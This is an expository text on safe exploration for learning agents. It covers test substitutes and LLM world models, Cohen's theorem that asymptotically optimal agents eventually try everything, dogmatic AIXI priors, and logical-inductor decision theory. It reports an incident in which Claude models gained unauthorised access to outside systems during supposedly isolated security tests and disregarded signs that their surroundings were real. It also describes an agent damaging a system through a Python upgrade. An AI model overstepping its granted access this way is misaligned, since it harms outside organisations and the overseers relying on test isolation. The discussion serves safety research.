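A learning agent can avoid a dangerous test by running a simulator, trying the action on a smaller scale, reasoning from similar actions, watching someone else, or asking a mentor. Any of these substitutes can miss the danger, and the calculation in the lake example gives a limit on how often.

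At a 20% chance of thin ice, knowing whether the ice holds is worth 8 to the robot over its life, and getting the answer by crossing costs it 18. Suppose it can first winch a loaded sledge across. Sound ice always carries the sledge, but thin ice also carries it with probability m. If the robot crosses only after the sledge has got across, it keeps the whole benefit of 8, because it still uses the shortcut whenever the ice is sound. But it also drives onto a share m of the thin ice. The test is worth

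8 − 18m,

less whatever the sledge costs. With m = 0 the test is perfect, and with m = 1 the robot might as well have crossed untested. The limit on m is about 0.44. If the sledge misses more thin ice than that, the robot should stay on the road even after watching it cross safely.

The substitute has to be better when more is at stake. If the villagers drink from the lake and would lose 9 per trip if the robot sank, as before, the limit on m falls to 0.04. A second test helps only if it fails for different reasons. If two methods each miss half of the thin ice independently, together they miss a quarter. But if the sledge misses half of it because it is too light, a second run with the same sledge will miss the same ice.

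Another problem is finding m, which requires comparing the test's results with ice that really was thin. The evidence therefore comes from breaking ice deliberately where it does no harm, or from earlier accidents.

### Small trials

Freeman can use a small patch of forest as a test because he assumed that the part reveals the truth about the whole. That assumption may not hold for ice, since a lake that bears fifty kilograms may not bear five hundred. A small trial is most useful when the danger shows up gradually as the scale increases, and least useful when the danger appears only above a threshold that the trial doesn't reach.

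The trial must also be harmless, or at least reversible. According to *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), a software agent that changes files, databases or access rights can restore the earlier state exactly only if it has a full record of that state, it can write the state back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the changed state. An agent that emails a confidential file to one person instead of a thousand runs a smaller trial, but it still discloses the file, and restoring a backup cannot undo the disclosure.

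Undoing an action can also do damage. In some of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, someone else edited a file after the agent had changed it. Restoring the copy saved before the agent's edit erased the other person's work.

Their scheme sorts actions into five classes and by default puts any unrecognised action in the class that is hardest to undo. That default is sensible for an agent that can't safely find out by trying. Of the 536 tools in their register, 115 carry this label, but the labels are drafts. When one of the two authors reviewed 148 of them with an AI system's help, only 75 ratings matched the draft. The review rated 67 of the other 73 as harder to undo than the draft had. Given this much disagreement, judging whether a trial is reversible is evidently difficult.

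### Similar actions and other people's choices

An agent can also draw conclusions about an untested action from similar ones. A robot that has crossed twenty frozen ponds in the same cold spell has some reason to think the ice on the twenty-first will hold, and some methods use such similarities to certify neighbouring actions as safe. But similarity can also preserve a false estimate, as an experiment with human learners shows.

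Hayes, Young and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Learning Traps Through Social Learning*, asked 174 adults to play beekeepers. On each turn a participant saw a bee and chose to harvest honey or keep away. Harvesting from a friendly bee earned one point, and harvesting from a dangerous bee lost three. Keeping away left the score unchanged and didn't show whether the bee was dangerous. The bees differed in body pattern, wings and number of legs. Two of these features determined whether a bee was dangerous, and only one of their four combinations was, for instance striped bees with double wings.

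After 64 turns, about a third of the participants had found this rule. Another third had settled on a simpler one, such as avoiding all striped bees. The simple rule never leads to a sting, but it earns 8 points in a round of sixteen bees where the best rule earns 12. Nor can it correct itself, since someone who avoids all striped bees never discovers that half of them are friendly. (Psychologists call this a learning trap. It is a trap in a milder sense than the bottom of the lake, because the participant can leave at any time.)

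The participants then watched another player, who was in fact simulated, make 32 choices. They saw which bees the player approached, but not what happened next. Of the participants using the simple rule, nearly 40% switched to the best rule after watching a player use it, while 93% of those who watched a player use the simple rule kept it. In a second experiment with 150 adults, around 30% of people stuck on a poor rule still found the best one after watching a player use a different rule that was just as poor. People who already knew the best rule kept it whatever they watched. The groups were small, with 56 stuck participants in the first experiment and 50 in the second, but earlier attempts to free people from such traps had mostly failed.

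Watching helped because it led people to return to the bees they had been avoiding. They approached about 64% of the bees in the final phase after seeing the best rule, compared with 50% after seeing their own. They still had to test those bees themselves, at the risk of a three-point sting. Seeing the outcomes as well would have been a substitute for testing, and Hayes and colleagues note that people fall into these traps less often when they learn the results of the options they passed over. A robot that sees only that others set out across the lake has a reason to recheck its estimate. To learn whether the ice would hold it too, the robot needs to see them arrive and know whether they were as heavy as it is.

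### Predicting before acting

A simulator lets an agent explore freely. The robot can fall through simulated ice a thousand times, learn which conditions are associated with sinking, and then behave cautiously on the real lake. Engineers have long built physics-based simulators for robots and vehicles. Researchers have recently tried using language models as simulators, or world models, for agents that use computers, reasoning that a model trained on much of the internet can often predict what a click will do.

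*Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that an agent on a live website can't take back an order it has submitted, so it can't always use the standard planning method of trying one path, going back, and trying another. Their system, WebDreamer, proposes several actions and has a language model describe how each would change the page. A model then scores each imagined result as completing the task, being on track or being wrong, and WebDreamer carries out the action with the best average score.

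Using GPT-4o, now an old model, an agent that predicted the results of actions before choosing one completed 37% of the tasks on one set of real websites, against 26% for an agent that acted without looking ahead. On a test site that researchers could reset after each attempt, the predicting agent completed 23.6% of tasks and an agent that explored by clicking and going back completed 26.2%, so prediction gave most of the benefit of trial and error without trying the actions out on the site.

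These figures count completed tasks, not the harmful actions the agent avoided. Looking two or three steps ahead worked less well than looking one step ahead, mainly because the model began to generate actions that used buttons missing from the predicted page. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes a general trade-off in which a shallow look ahead takes little computation but can miss later consequences, while the computation needed for a deeper one grows exponentially.

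*R-WoM* (Mei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) measured how three language models' predictions weaken over longer stretches. The models picked the true next screen out of two 77% to 86% of the time, but when they had to lay out a whole procedure, only 50% to 65% of their plans matched how the software worked. Giving them relevant tutorials raised this to between 85% and 95%. A tutorial records what happened when other people tried, so the improvement came from a simple form of independent learning, reading instructions.

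*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports that training a model to predict its environment raised its accuracy on command-line tasks from 69.9% to 78.3%. In one task, the trained model foresaw that a mail server would reject unknown recipients before consulting the routing settings, so it changed the right setting. The untrained model had the order backwards and experimented until it ran out of time. But if each prediction is right 78% of the time and errors are independent, the chance of getting five in a row right is below 30%.

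Overall accuracy also doesn't measure m, the share of dangerous actions that a simulator passes as safe. A model could predict thousands of harmless clicks correctly and still miss the one that deletes a customer's records. Gu and colleagues trained their own world model on 3.1 million interactions, after filtering out potentially harmful data. This filtering is a reasonable precaution, but it may leave a model with few examples of the actions whose consequences it most needs to predict. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) notes that deleting a file may produce no informative output. A model that learns only to predict what appears on the screen can therefore do so correctly without predicting that the file is lost.

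*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) addresses harm that appears late. It describes an agent that upgrades the computer's own version of Python to get a project running. The upgrade looks harmless, but other services depend on the old version, and the owner may have to reinstall the whole system. SafePred uses a language model to predict each proposed action's immediate effect and its longer-term effect on the task, including whether it would create an obstacle that no one can remove. It compares both predictions with a list of safety rules and discards actions above a risk threshold. If none is left, it gives the agent an explanation and has it try again.

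Chen and colleagues predict long-term effects in a single step because step-by-step predictions drift. They report safety scores above 97.6% on two benchmarks, but one consists of attacks they class as short-term risks, so the score on that benchmark is not evidence about delayed harm.

An accurate simulator is useful only to an agent that consults it. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, gave agents an exact copy of their environment in which to try actions first. One task was FrozenLake, a game in which the agent has to cross a frozen lake without falling in. Because the copy was exact, m was zero. Even so, most models did worse on average with the simulator than without it. The exceptions were the models in the GPT-5 family.

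Some agents used the simulator in fewer than 1% of cases, and when agents used it, they misused the results about 15% of the time. Larger GPT models used it less than smaller ones, apparently because they were more confident in their own reasoning. All these models are more than a year old, and newer ones may do better. Still, the experiment separates two abilities an agent needs: recognizing when it needs a prediction and knowing how to get one.

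### When the simulation is wrong, or real

A simulator repeats the same errors on every run. If its designers left out a warm current under the eastern shore, the robot can cross that shore a million times in simulation and become more certain of a mistake. Searching the simulator for the best route makes this worse, because the search tends to find the places where its predictions are too optimistic, just as a robot choosing among a hundred lakes tends to pick those whose danger it has underestimated.

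The other danger is that a trial meant to be harmless has real effects because the test setting isn't isolated from the world. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be isolated simulations. It attributed the access to a configuration error, and judged that the models had also been reckless and tended to disregard or misread evidence that their surroundings were real.

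For the robot, such a leak has the same effect as a miss. Suppose its simulator is perfectly accurate, but the lake in front of it is the real one with probability w. If it drives on freely, it goes through real ice with probability 0.2w. With the villagers' water at stake, the answer is worth the risk only if w is below about 0.04, the same limit as for m. A "simulation" label is evidence about w, but it doesn't make w zero. If the robot then notices real-looking tyre tracks on the shore, it should raise its estimate of w and stay off the ice once that estimate passes a few per cent.

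## What no learner can guarantee in a world with traps

Sledges, simulators and other people's choices all give an agent some evidence before it commits. Plaut and colleagues describe a problem called Heaven or Hell, in which the agent has no such evidence. It has two untried actions. One brings high reward for ever and the other low reward for ever, and the agent can observe nothing beforehand that would help it tell which is which.

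Suppose the robot stands in front of two tunnels and can't come back through either. Beyond one it will earn 1 on every trip, and beyond the other it will earn 0. Let q be the probability that it takes the left tunnel. Its expected regret per trip is 1 − q if the left tunnel is the good one and q if the right one is. These add up to 1, so at least one is 1/2 or more. A cleverer robot does no better, because it can respond only to what it has observed, and it observes the same things in both worlds until it has gone through a tunnel.

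A safe alternative reduces this unavoidable regret but doesn't remove it. At the frozen lake, where the road gives a reward of 0.9, let q be the probability that the robot tries the ice on its first trip. Its expected regret per trip is 0.1(1 − q) if the ice is sound and 0.9q if it is thin. Setting q = 0.1 minimizes the larger of the two and makes both 0.09. If the villagers would also lose 9 per trip, the best q falls to 0.01 and the regret rises to 0.099, almost the full 0.1 that the shortcut is worth.

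*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, a forum post introducing this part of learning theory, gives the general definition. A set of possible worlds is learnable if there are policies, one for each discount factor γ, whose regret shrinks towards zero in every world in the set as γ approaches 1. Regret here is a share of the total value of the agent's future. Bandits are always learnable because, as at the shallow lake, a patient agent's losses from experimenting are small compared with its later gains. With the two tunnels, the regret doesn't depend on γ, so greater patience doesn't reduce it.

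Every positive result in this field therefore has to assume something that excludes Heaven or Hell. Usually the assumption is that every error is recoverable. Some researchers instead give the agent enough prior knowledge to avoid catastrophe, such as the exact safety constraint or a policy that is certain to be safe, while Plaut and colleagues give it a mentor.

### Asking only that the agent do well in the end

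Another response is to ask less of the agent. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011), Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter define a standard that ignores whatever the agent has already lost. Let h be the agent's history, meaning everything it has done and observed so far. Let V^π(h) be the value of its policy π from that point on, and V\*(h) the value of the best policy from the same point. The agent is asymptotically optimal if

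V\*(h) − V^π(h) → 0

as the history grows, whichever computable world it is in. A world is computable if a program could calculate its probabilities. At every step, theorists rescale the values so that a constant reward of r is worth r. Without this, discounting alone would shrink every difference to zero.

The strong version of the standard requires the difference to go to zero with probability 1, while the weak version requires this only of its average over time. Suppose one action yields a reward two times in three and another one time in three. A learner that deliberately takes the worse action only on steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on meets the weak version but not the strong one, because its mistakes become rarer but never stop.

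Lattimore and Hutter proved that no agent can meet the strong standard under any reasonable form of discounting. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) explains that this result applies to deterministic policies. The agent must keep exploring forever, and if it explores on a fixed schedule, it makes a definite mistake each time. An agent that explores on step t with probability 1/t also explores infinitely often, but its expected loss per step shrinks to zero.

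That simple schedule works for bandits but not for every computable world. If something is visible only on steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, the chances of exploring on those steps add up to just 1, so the agent may never see it. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) presents an agent called Inq that explores with a probability based on how much it expects to learn. Inq meets the strong standard if it plans only a bounded distance ahead. A version of Thompson sampling meets the weak standard.

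Theorists have kept asymptotic optimality as a standard, even though a robot under the ice meets it, because the alternatives also have problems. One alternative is Pareto optimality, which requires only that no other policy do at least as well in every world and better in some world. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that every policy meets this requirement if the set of possible worlds includes all computable ones, since for any policy there is a world that rewards it and punishes the rest. Another alternative, Bayes-optimality, depends on the prior. Leike concludes that asymptotic optimality is the only standard for general worlds that is both objective and nontrivial.

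### The agent has to try everything

Cohen and colleagues prove that even this undemanding standard is dangerous. Their theorem covers any event that would show up in the agent's history, such as the robot sinking or the villagers' water turning acid. With probability 1, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent either causes the event or permanently loses any real opportunity to do so.

The theorem depends on the No Heaven Assumption, which requires that the value available to the agent not come arbitrarily close to the highest possible reward, set here at 1. The agent may still receive a reward of 1 now and then, even infinitely often, as long as it can't secure one nearly all the time. The lake with sound ice violates this assumption, because crossing it earns 1 on every trip forever. A robot that recognised this could stop exploring. So suppose instead that neither the road nor the lake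 ever averages more than 0.9.

The main step of the proof is the Try Everything Lemma. If a recognisable situation keeps coming up, then for any plan a program could carry out and any number of steps m, the agent will carry out m steps of the plan from that situation infinitely often.

To see why, take the one-step plan "drive onto the lake" and the situation "on the shore on a frosty morning". Suppose the robot does this five times and then never again, although frosty mornings keep coming. Imagine a second world that is identical to the real one until the robot drives onto the lake for the sixth time, and gives the highest reward from then on. This world is computable, so an asymptotically optimal robot has to do well there too.

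But the robot never makes the sixth attempt, so its history is the same in both worlds. On every frosty morning in the second world, the best policy is worth 1 and the robot's policy is worth at most 0.9. The difference never falls below 0.1 on those mornings, so the robot isn't asymptotically optimal in that world, which contradicts the starting assumption. The same reasoning applies if it stops after five thousand attempts.

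The result for longer plans follows by induction. If the robot completes the first m − 1 steps infinitely often but the whole plan only five times, it is infinitely often one step away from a sixth completion, and in the second world that step leads to heaven.

The rest of the theorem is about repeated chances. Suppose that on certain frosty mornings, driving onto the lake gives the robot a 1% chance of sinking. The lemma guarantees that it will drive out on such mornings infinitely often. The probability that it hasn't sunk is about 37% after a hundred attempts and 0.7% after five hundred, and approaches zero as the attempts continue. The argument works for any event, so the robot would also find every treasure that stayed within reach, if it survived long enough.

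The theorem is slightly weaker for weakly asymptotically optimal agents, because it applies only to events that the agent can cause in situations that make up a lasting share of its life. If a dangerous situation arises only on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the agent may avoid the danger.

### What "incapacitated" means

Cohen and colleagues call an agent "incapacitated" if destruction has become inaccessible to it. This means that, for any fixed probability above zero, the agent does not keep returning to any recognisable situation in which some plan of fixed length would give it at least that chance of being destroyed.

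They admit that the word doesn't suit a chess program, which can't destroy itself and is no less capable as a result. An advanced agent in the real world is different because almost any useful ability can also be used for self-harm. They point out that someone can destroy themselves even with a pen, as staff at mental hospitals know.

If an engineer puts a fence around the lake, sinking becomes inaccessible, and the robot can still deliver parcels. Under the theorem, a disaster also counts as inaccessible if the chance of causing it keeps shrinking towards zero, for example because the ice gets thicker every year. But the engineer would need a fence for every disaster that matters, including those nobody has thought of, because the agent will eventually try everything the fences allow.

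The term "destruction" is deliberately undefined in the theorem. It could mean that all future rewards are zero, or that the agent's actions no longer affect what it observes. If an agent copies itself to another machine before the first one fails, it may be arguable whether the agent was destroyed. The proof works for any of these definitions.

### Exploration or the standard?

In a forum post about the paper *Curiosity killed the cat and the asymptotically optimal*, Cohen concludes, "exploration isn't safe. Don't do it." He would have a person or another trusted entity explore on the agent's behalf, and the paper describes an agent, Mentee, that works this way.

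The proof supports a somewhat narrower conclusion. The robot has to go back onto the lake because it is required to do well in every computable world, including one where the first 5,000 attempts bring nothing and the 5,001st brings heaven. An agent that is allowed to dismiss such a world as too unlikely to matter can stop trying.

A Bayes-optimal robot does this. Suppose each crossing carries a 1% chance of sinking and otherwise gives no more reward than the road. As in Cohen and colleagues' example of an agent that stops exploring, the robot gives probability 1/2 to the hypothesis that no crossing will ever bring heaven, 1/4 to the hypothesis that the first will, and smaller and smaller amounts to later crossings. After twelve failures, the chance that any later crossing will bring heaven is 1/14. Heaven would add 0.1 per trip, so that chance is worth at most about 0.007 per trip, less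 than the 0.009 that one more crossing loses on average. The robot should therefore stop for good after at most a dozen failures, having run about an 11% risk of sinking, whereas the asymptotically optimal robot keeps going until it sinks.

In the comments on Cohen's post, Wei Dai asks why the conclusion isn't to use Bayes-optimality instead. Cohen replies that his simplest proposal does use a Bayes-optimal agent, but that knowing an agent is Bayes-optimal is little help in predicting how much it will explore. Exploration depends on the prior, and almost any policy is Bayes-optimal under some prior that includes every computable world. A Bayes-optimal agent balances learning and safety less badly than an asymptotically optimal one, but it isn't guaranteed to balance them well.

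Another commenter objects that people don't need to prepare for every possible universe, because they can be confident that the laws of physics won't change tomorrow. Cohen agrees about physics but thinks more realistic kinds of uncertainty still force a choice between giving up knowledge and risking destruction.

Rohin Shah, then the writer of the *Alignment Newsletter*, defends a limited form of exploration. An agent with a good model of its surroundings can explore where it is uncertain about the reward but confident that nothing permanent will go wrong. He often tries new foods without knowing whether he will like them, but he is quite sure they won't poison him. This seems right and is compatible with the theorem. An agent that explores only under these conditions never tries some things, so it isn't asymptotically optimal, but that is no reason to think it is behaving badly. *AIXIjs*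 (2017), which describes software for experimenting with such agents, similarly treats the search for a better standard as an open problem.

### An agent that obeys for fear of hell

Cohen's reply to Wei Dai relies on an earlier result about AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI is Bayes-optimal under a universal prior, which gives some probability to every computable world and more to simpler ones. A world is simpler if the shortest program that describes it is shorter, and that length depends on the programming language. For a system that only makes predictions, changing the language adds at most a fixed number of errors, but Leike and Hutter show that there is no such limit for an agent that acts.

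A dogmatic prior combines an ordinary universal prior with a hell world built around any computable policy, such as "always take the road". As long as the agent follows the policy, the hell world produces exactly the observations and rewards that the ordinary prior predicts. If the agent ever deviates, its reward drops to 0 and stays there forever. The hell world and the ordinary prior are weighted in the ratio of 1 to ε, where ε is a small positive number. The combination is still a universal prior, since every computable world keeps some probability.

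With ε = 0.01, the agent gives the hell world a probability of 0.99. If it disobeys, it can expect at most 0.01/1.01, or about 0.0099, even if every ordinary world gives the maximum reward for disobedience. If it obeys, it can expect whatever the policy normally earns, so disobeying is worse as long as the policy is worth more than 0.01.

The agent also never finds out that it is wrong. While it obeys, the hell world and the ordinary prior give the same probability to everything it sees, so no observation can change their relative probability. The agent's predictions about its own policy keep improving, but the probability it gives the hell world stays at 99%.

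The policy can be worse than random guessing. Suppose the agent earns 1 for each bit of a sequence that it predicts correctly, and the policy gets only every third bit right. An agent with the matching dogmatic prior sticks to the policy and earns an average of 1/3, while random guessing would earn 1/2. In a LessWrong discussion of the result, *Versions of AIXI can be arbitrarily stupid*, one commenter imagines an agent whose policy is to output "I am stupid" repeatedly. An operator who gave it no reward could eventually make it expect less than ε from following the policy, and it would then risk departing from it. But if ε is tiny, an occasional stray reward from a cosmic ray might be enough to keep the expected reward above ε.

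Such priors are hard to exclude by banning strange programming languages. One could require that the language run ordinary-language programs using only a short translator, but for the dogmatic prior with ε = 0.01, that translator needs only about 7 extra bits. One could also require a short translator in the other direction, but Leike and Hutter point out that someone still has to decide which language counts as ordinary.

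There are two exceptions. If the agent maximizes only its next reward, the possibility of hell later on doesn't affect its choices. And if it considers only ergodic MDPs and looks further and further ahead as time passes, its Bayes-optimal policy is strongly asymptotically optimal. This fits a theorem in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*: if a set of worlds is learnable, a Bayes-optimal agent that gives each of them some probability learns the set as γ approaches 1. A sufficiently patient agent can therefore correct a false belief that an action is hazardous, provided that none of the worlds it considers contains a trap.

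### Is the dogmatic agent making a mistake?

The agent is right to obey, given its beliefs. Under the break-even rule, the delivery robot should not cross when the probability of ruin is above 0.1, and the dogmatic agent puts that probability at 0.99. Several commenters on LessWrong therefore blame the prior, which gives the hell world an artificially high probability.

The hell world has the same structure as the second world in the proof of the Try Everything Lemma. Both are consistent with everything the agent has seen and differ from the ordinary world only after a step the agent hasn't taken. An asymptotically optimal agent must act as if that step might lead to heaven, however unlikely this is, so it explores until something destroys it. A dogmatic agent never explores because it is almost certain that the step leads to hell. Experience can't correct either agent until it takes the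 step, and how much each should explore depends on how likely these worlds are to begin with.

One proposal in the LessWrong discussion is an initial learning phase in which an operator controls the agent and makes it take various actions, so that it learns they don't lead to hell. A critic asks how the operator would know when the agent had tried enough. The agent's prior might give a large weight to a world just like this one, except that wonderful things happen if someone blows up the sun, and no reasonable training phase would test that.

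The same critic argues that no minimum rate of exploration would suit every prior. Suppose two theories of physics fit all the evidence so far, and the only experiment that could tell them apart would destroy the universe if one of them were true. Whether the agent should run it depends on how probable that theory is. A minimum rate is unnecessary if the agent's prior is good, and could force the agent to run the experiment if the prior is bad.

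### Do false traps give themselves away?

*Musings on Exploration*, a forum post that opposes forced exploration, argues that a dogmatic prior is an extreme case and that a reasonable agent may rarely face an imaginary danger that it cannot safely disprove.

First, the causes of a trap usually have other effects that an agent can observe. An agent can learn from smaller tests and models that launching a full nuclear arsenal would be disastrous. If a powerful particle accelerator could trigger the collapse of the vacuum, converting space itself into a different state, the physical laws responsible would presumably have effects at lower energies too. For a false fear to last, taking the feared action must be the only way to tell the dangerous world from the harmless one.

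A world in which one particular action is secretly fatal needs an extra law that applies only to that action. Describing the law takes additional bits, and under a simplicity prior each bit halves the world's probability. Twenty extra bits make the fatal world about a million times less probable than the same world without the law. A real trap usually takes far fewer extra bits to describe, because ordinary physics already implies that thin ice breaks under a heavy robot.

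Together these points make a good argument when the hazards are ordinary. For the robot, whose limit is 0.1, an extra law of four bits is improbable enough to ignore. The argument is weaker when more is at stake, because the law behind a disaster ten times as large must be about 3.3 bits longer before the agent can ignore it. The law would have to take about fifty bits, or roughly six typed characters, to be as improbable as the 10⁻¹⁵ that Kent calculated for experiments that might destroy the Earth. The argument also assumes a sensible programming language, because a language like Leike and Hutter's can describe the hell world very briefly. The post acknowledges that an agent can get stuck in such a fear, and suggests having it defer to a human until it has learned more about the world.

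Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the learning theory of AI alignment, raises two objections in the comments. The first is that a simple hypothesis might describe a world in which another intelligence makes accurate predictions until a critical moment and then makes manipulative ones. Kosoy calls this an acausal attack, because the intelligence need not have any physical contact with the agent. The agent can't detect the attack from earlier evidence, because the hypothesis predicted all of it correctly. She proposes that the agent hand the decision to a human at exactly the critical moment.

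*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives an example of how misleading evidence can control a Bayes-optimal agent through hope. The agent has a good action and a bad one, and its observations, some of which are pleasant, don't depend on which it takes. The observations happen to spell out a message in Morse code, which promises a long run of pleasant observations if the agent keeps taking the bad action until a certain turn. The agent complies, but the promised run doesn't come. The next message contains an apology for the lie and a bigger offer for a longer wait. Under some priors, the agent keeps complying for a substantial part of its life. The worlds it considers contain no traps and form a learnable set, but its actual world isn't one of them.

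### What counts as a trap depends on the hypotheses

Kosoy's second objection is that "trap" isn't simply a property of the world. Suppose action A leads to heaven with probability 70% and otherwise to hell, while action B leads to each with probability 50%. If these probabilities describe real chance, such as a wheel spun after the agent has chosen, there is no trap. The agent should take A, and because nobody could do better, its regret is zero even when it ends up in hell.

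Now suppose the outcomes are already fixed and the same probabilities describe the agent's ignorance. If the two outcomes are independent, there are four possible worlds.

| World | Probability | Best achievable | Result of taking A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both actions lead to heaven | 0.35 | 1 | 1 |
| Only A leads to heaven | 0.35 | 1 | 1 |
| Only B leads to heaven | 0.15 | 1 | 0 |
| Neither leads to heaven | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |

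Someone who knew which world it was would reach heaven with probability 0.85. The agent still does best by taking A, which gets it there with probability 0.7. But its expected regret is now 0.15, and being more patient doesn't reduce it, because A is a trap in the third world.

The agent has the same options, probabilities and best action in both cases. The only difference is whether its regret is measured against someone who knows the odds or someone who knows the outcome. The same applies to the two tunnels. If a fair coin decides where they lead after the robot has entered, the robot's regret is zero, but if their destinations were fixed all along, its average regret is one half.

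Kosoy gives two examples from physics. Physicists think that quantum events are truly random, but suppose that a deeper theory could predict them. A gamble on a quantum event might then seem a sensible risk to an agent that knows only quantum theory, and suicide to someone who knows the deeper theory. For the second example, suppose that a controlled collapse of the vacuum is the only way to escape the heat death of the universe, in which no usable energy is left, but that the experiments needed to learn to control it might set off an uncontrolled collapse. An agent that treats the possible kinds of vacuum as separate hypotheses faces a trap. If the agent has a theory that gives each kind a probability, it has a well-defined best strategy, but that strategy may still end in disaster.

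She concludes that it probably isn't realistic to promise an agent that will almost certainly deal with every trap, but that it is realistic to aim for one that acts optimally given its designers' beliefs. This guarantee is considerably weaker because it covers only how the agent uses those beliefs, not whether they are true. In another discussion, she doubts that this account is complete. Early experimenters with electricity and chemical reactions knew too little physics to be sure that they wouldn't destroy the world, yet their optimism served them well. That record is weaker evidence than it looks, however, because nobody would have survived to report an experiment that destroyed the world.

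### Why planning around traps is hard

Regret can also be averaged over a prior. A prior is learnable if this average goes to zero as γ approaches 1, and Kosoy points out that priors with traps are generally not learnable. There are exceptions. An agent may be able to study its surroundings from a safe place until it knows which actions are irreversible, and Kosoy has proposed a scheme in which the set of actions the agent knows to be safe expands as it learns.

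When a prior isn't learnable, the natural aim is still to act Bayes-optimally, but computing how to do so is NP-hard, even when every hypothesis is a small deterministic MDP. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the size of the problem.

A one-way road shows where the difficulty comes from. The robot drives along it once, turning left or right at each of n forks. It has m equally probable hypotheses, each a list of lucky turns, such as "left at fork 2, right at fork 5, left at fork 9". Any turn on the true hypothesis's list takes the robot straight to heaven. If it reaches the end of the road without making one of those turns, it goes to hell.

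As long as the robot is still on the road, it has learned only that its turns so far weren't lucky, and it could have planned for that before it set off. The best policy is therefore a fixed sequence of turns that contains a lucky turn for as many hypotheses as possible. Finding such a sequence is the maximum satisfiability problem, which is NP-hard. The robot could check every sequence with 20 forks, where there are roughly one million, but not with 300, where there are more sequences than atoms in the observable universe.

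Approximating the best possible value to within less than 1/m is also NP-hard. An algorithm that always did so would find a sequence that works for all m hypotheses whenever there is one, and finding such a sequence is NP-hard. One exists exactly when the prior is learnable, so even checking whether the robot can be sure of reaching heaven is NP-hard.

Without traps, an agent can learn first and plan afterwards. Thompson sampling then comes close to Bayes-optimal behaviour for a patient agent, and with a short list of small MDPs it runs in polynomial time. On the one-way road, the robot has to finish planning before it can learn anything useful. If it could turn round and drive back, it would only have to try both turns at every fork, which would take at most 2n attempts.

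## Forced exploration in logical inductor decision theory

The robot on the one-way road has a list of hypotheses but can't work out what they recommend. Bayesian theories usually avoid this difficulty by assuming that an agent knows everything its beliefs imply. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) drops that assumption and describes a reasoner with limited computing power that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before it can prove or refute them. When Garrabrant and others tried to build a decision theory on this reasoner, they found that it could keep a false estimate of an action's value forever, even in a problem that specifies the value. Forced exploration is the obvious way to correct such estimates.

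### A market in mathematical statements

A reasoner can be unsure whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, even though it could find out by calculation alone. Ordinary probability theory does not allow this kind of uncertainty, because it requires a statement to be at least as probable as anything that implies it. In logic, "1 + 1 = 2" implies every mathematical truth, so if the digit is a 7, a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of that as of 1 + 1 = 2.

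A logical inductor treats probabilities as prices in a market. Each statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and a price of 50 cents means a probability of one half. Computer programs trade these shares at the current prices while a slow theorem prover settles one statement after another. Roughly, the prices qualify as a logical inductor if no trading program that runs in polynomial time and risks only a finite amount can make unlimited profits.

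If shares in "the nth digit of π is a 7" kept selling for 30 cents, for example, a program could get rich by selling them, because only about one in ten pays out. So the price has to settle near 10 cents, unless there is a quick way to calculate the digits. Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that computes such prices by balancing the trades of many programs with limited budgets. They point out that the algorithm is impractical, that its guarantees concern the long run, and that it isn't a method for making decisions.

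### The 5-and-10 problem

An agent is also a program, so "the agent takes the $10" is a mathematical statement and has a price. Statements about the agent's utility, the number it tries to maximise, also have prices. The agent can therefore use the market to calculate its expected utility conditional on each action, and take the action with the highest expected utility.

Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, applies this rule to a trivial choice. In each round the agent takes either $5 or $10, for a utility of 0.5 or 1. It should learn to take the $10, but Garrabrant constructs a logical inductor with which the agent ends up taking the $5 forever.

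The construction gives one trader most of the money at the start. This trader deals in conditional contracts, which are void unless a condition holds. For example, it might sell contracts for 1 cent each that pay the buyer the round's utility in dollars if the agent takes the 10, and refund the cent if the agent takes the 5.

1. The trader's sales push the expected utility of taking the 10 down to about 0.01. Its other bets keep the estimate for the 5 at 0.5, which is correct.
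2. The agent compares 0.5 with 0.01 and takes the 5.
3. The contracts on the 10 are void, so the trader refunds the buyers and loses nothing.
4. The trader starts the next round as rich as before and makes the same bets.

Other traders may bet that the 10 is worth more, but they get refunds too, so they never become rich enough to raise the price.

The result is a decoy like those that trap greedy learners, because the agent correctly estimates the value of the action it takes and never tests its estimate for the other. Unlike the robot at the lake, which lacks a fact about the ice, this agent faces a problem with a fully specified utility formula. It is wrong about what would happen if it took the 10, which it never does.

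The mistake may not be robust. *EDT Solves 5 and 10 with Conditional Oracles* discusses a related, idealised agent and describes the bad outcome as extremely unstable, because the agent's estimates become perfect as soon as it gives any probability to taking the 10. *Passing Troll Bridge* argues that the construction has a gap. The standard algorithm limits a trader's purchases by what it might lose, and nobody can lose by buying shares in a proven statement. Once a proof appears that taking the 10 pays 10, even a poor trader can buy enough shares to overwhelm the rich one. The post nevertheless suggests that any logical inductor might end up taking either amount if proofs arrive in a suitable order. The gap also does little to help with physical hazards, because a robot can't prove from a definition that ice will hold.

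### Forcing the agent to take the other action

Garrabrant considers a repair in which the agent checks its predictions about its own action before it compares utilities. If it gives a probability below ε to taking the 5 or to taking the 10, it takes that action.

Suppose ε is 0.01 and "the agent takes the 10" is trading at half a cent. The agent then takes the 10, and everyone who sold at half a cent owes a dollar. Traders who sell below a cent keep losing money, so the price settles at about a cent. The agent takes the 10 in about one round in a hundred, and no trader can predict which.

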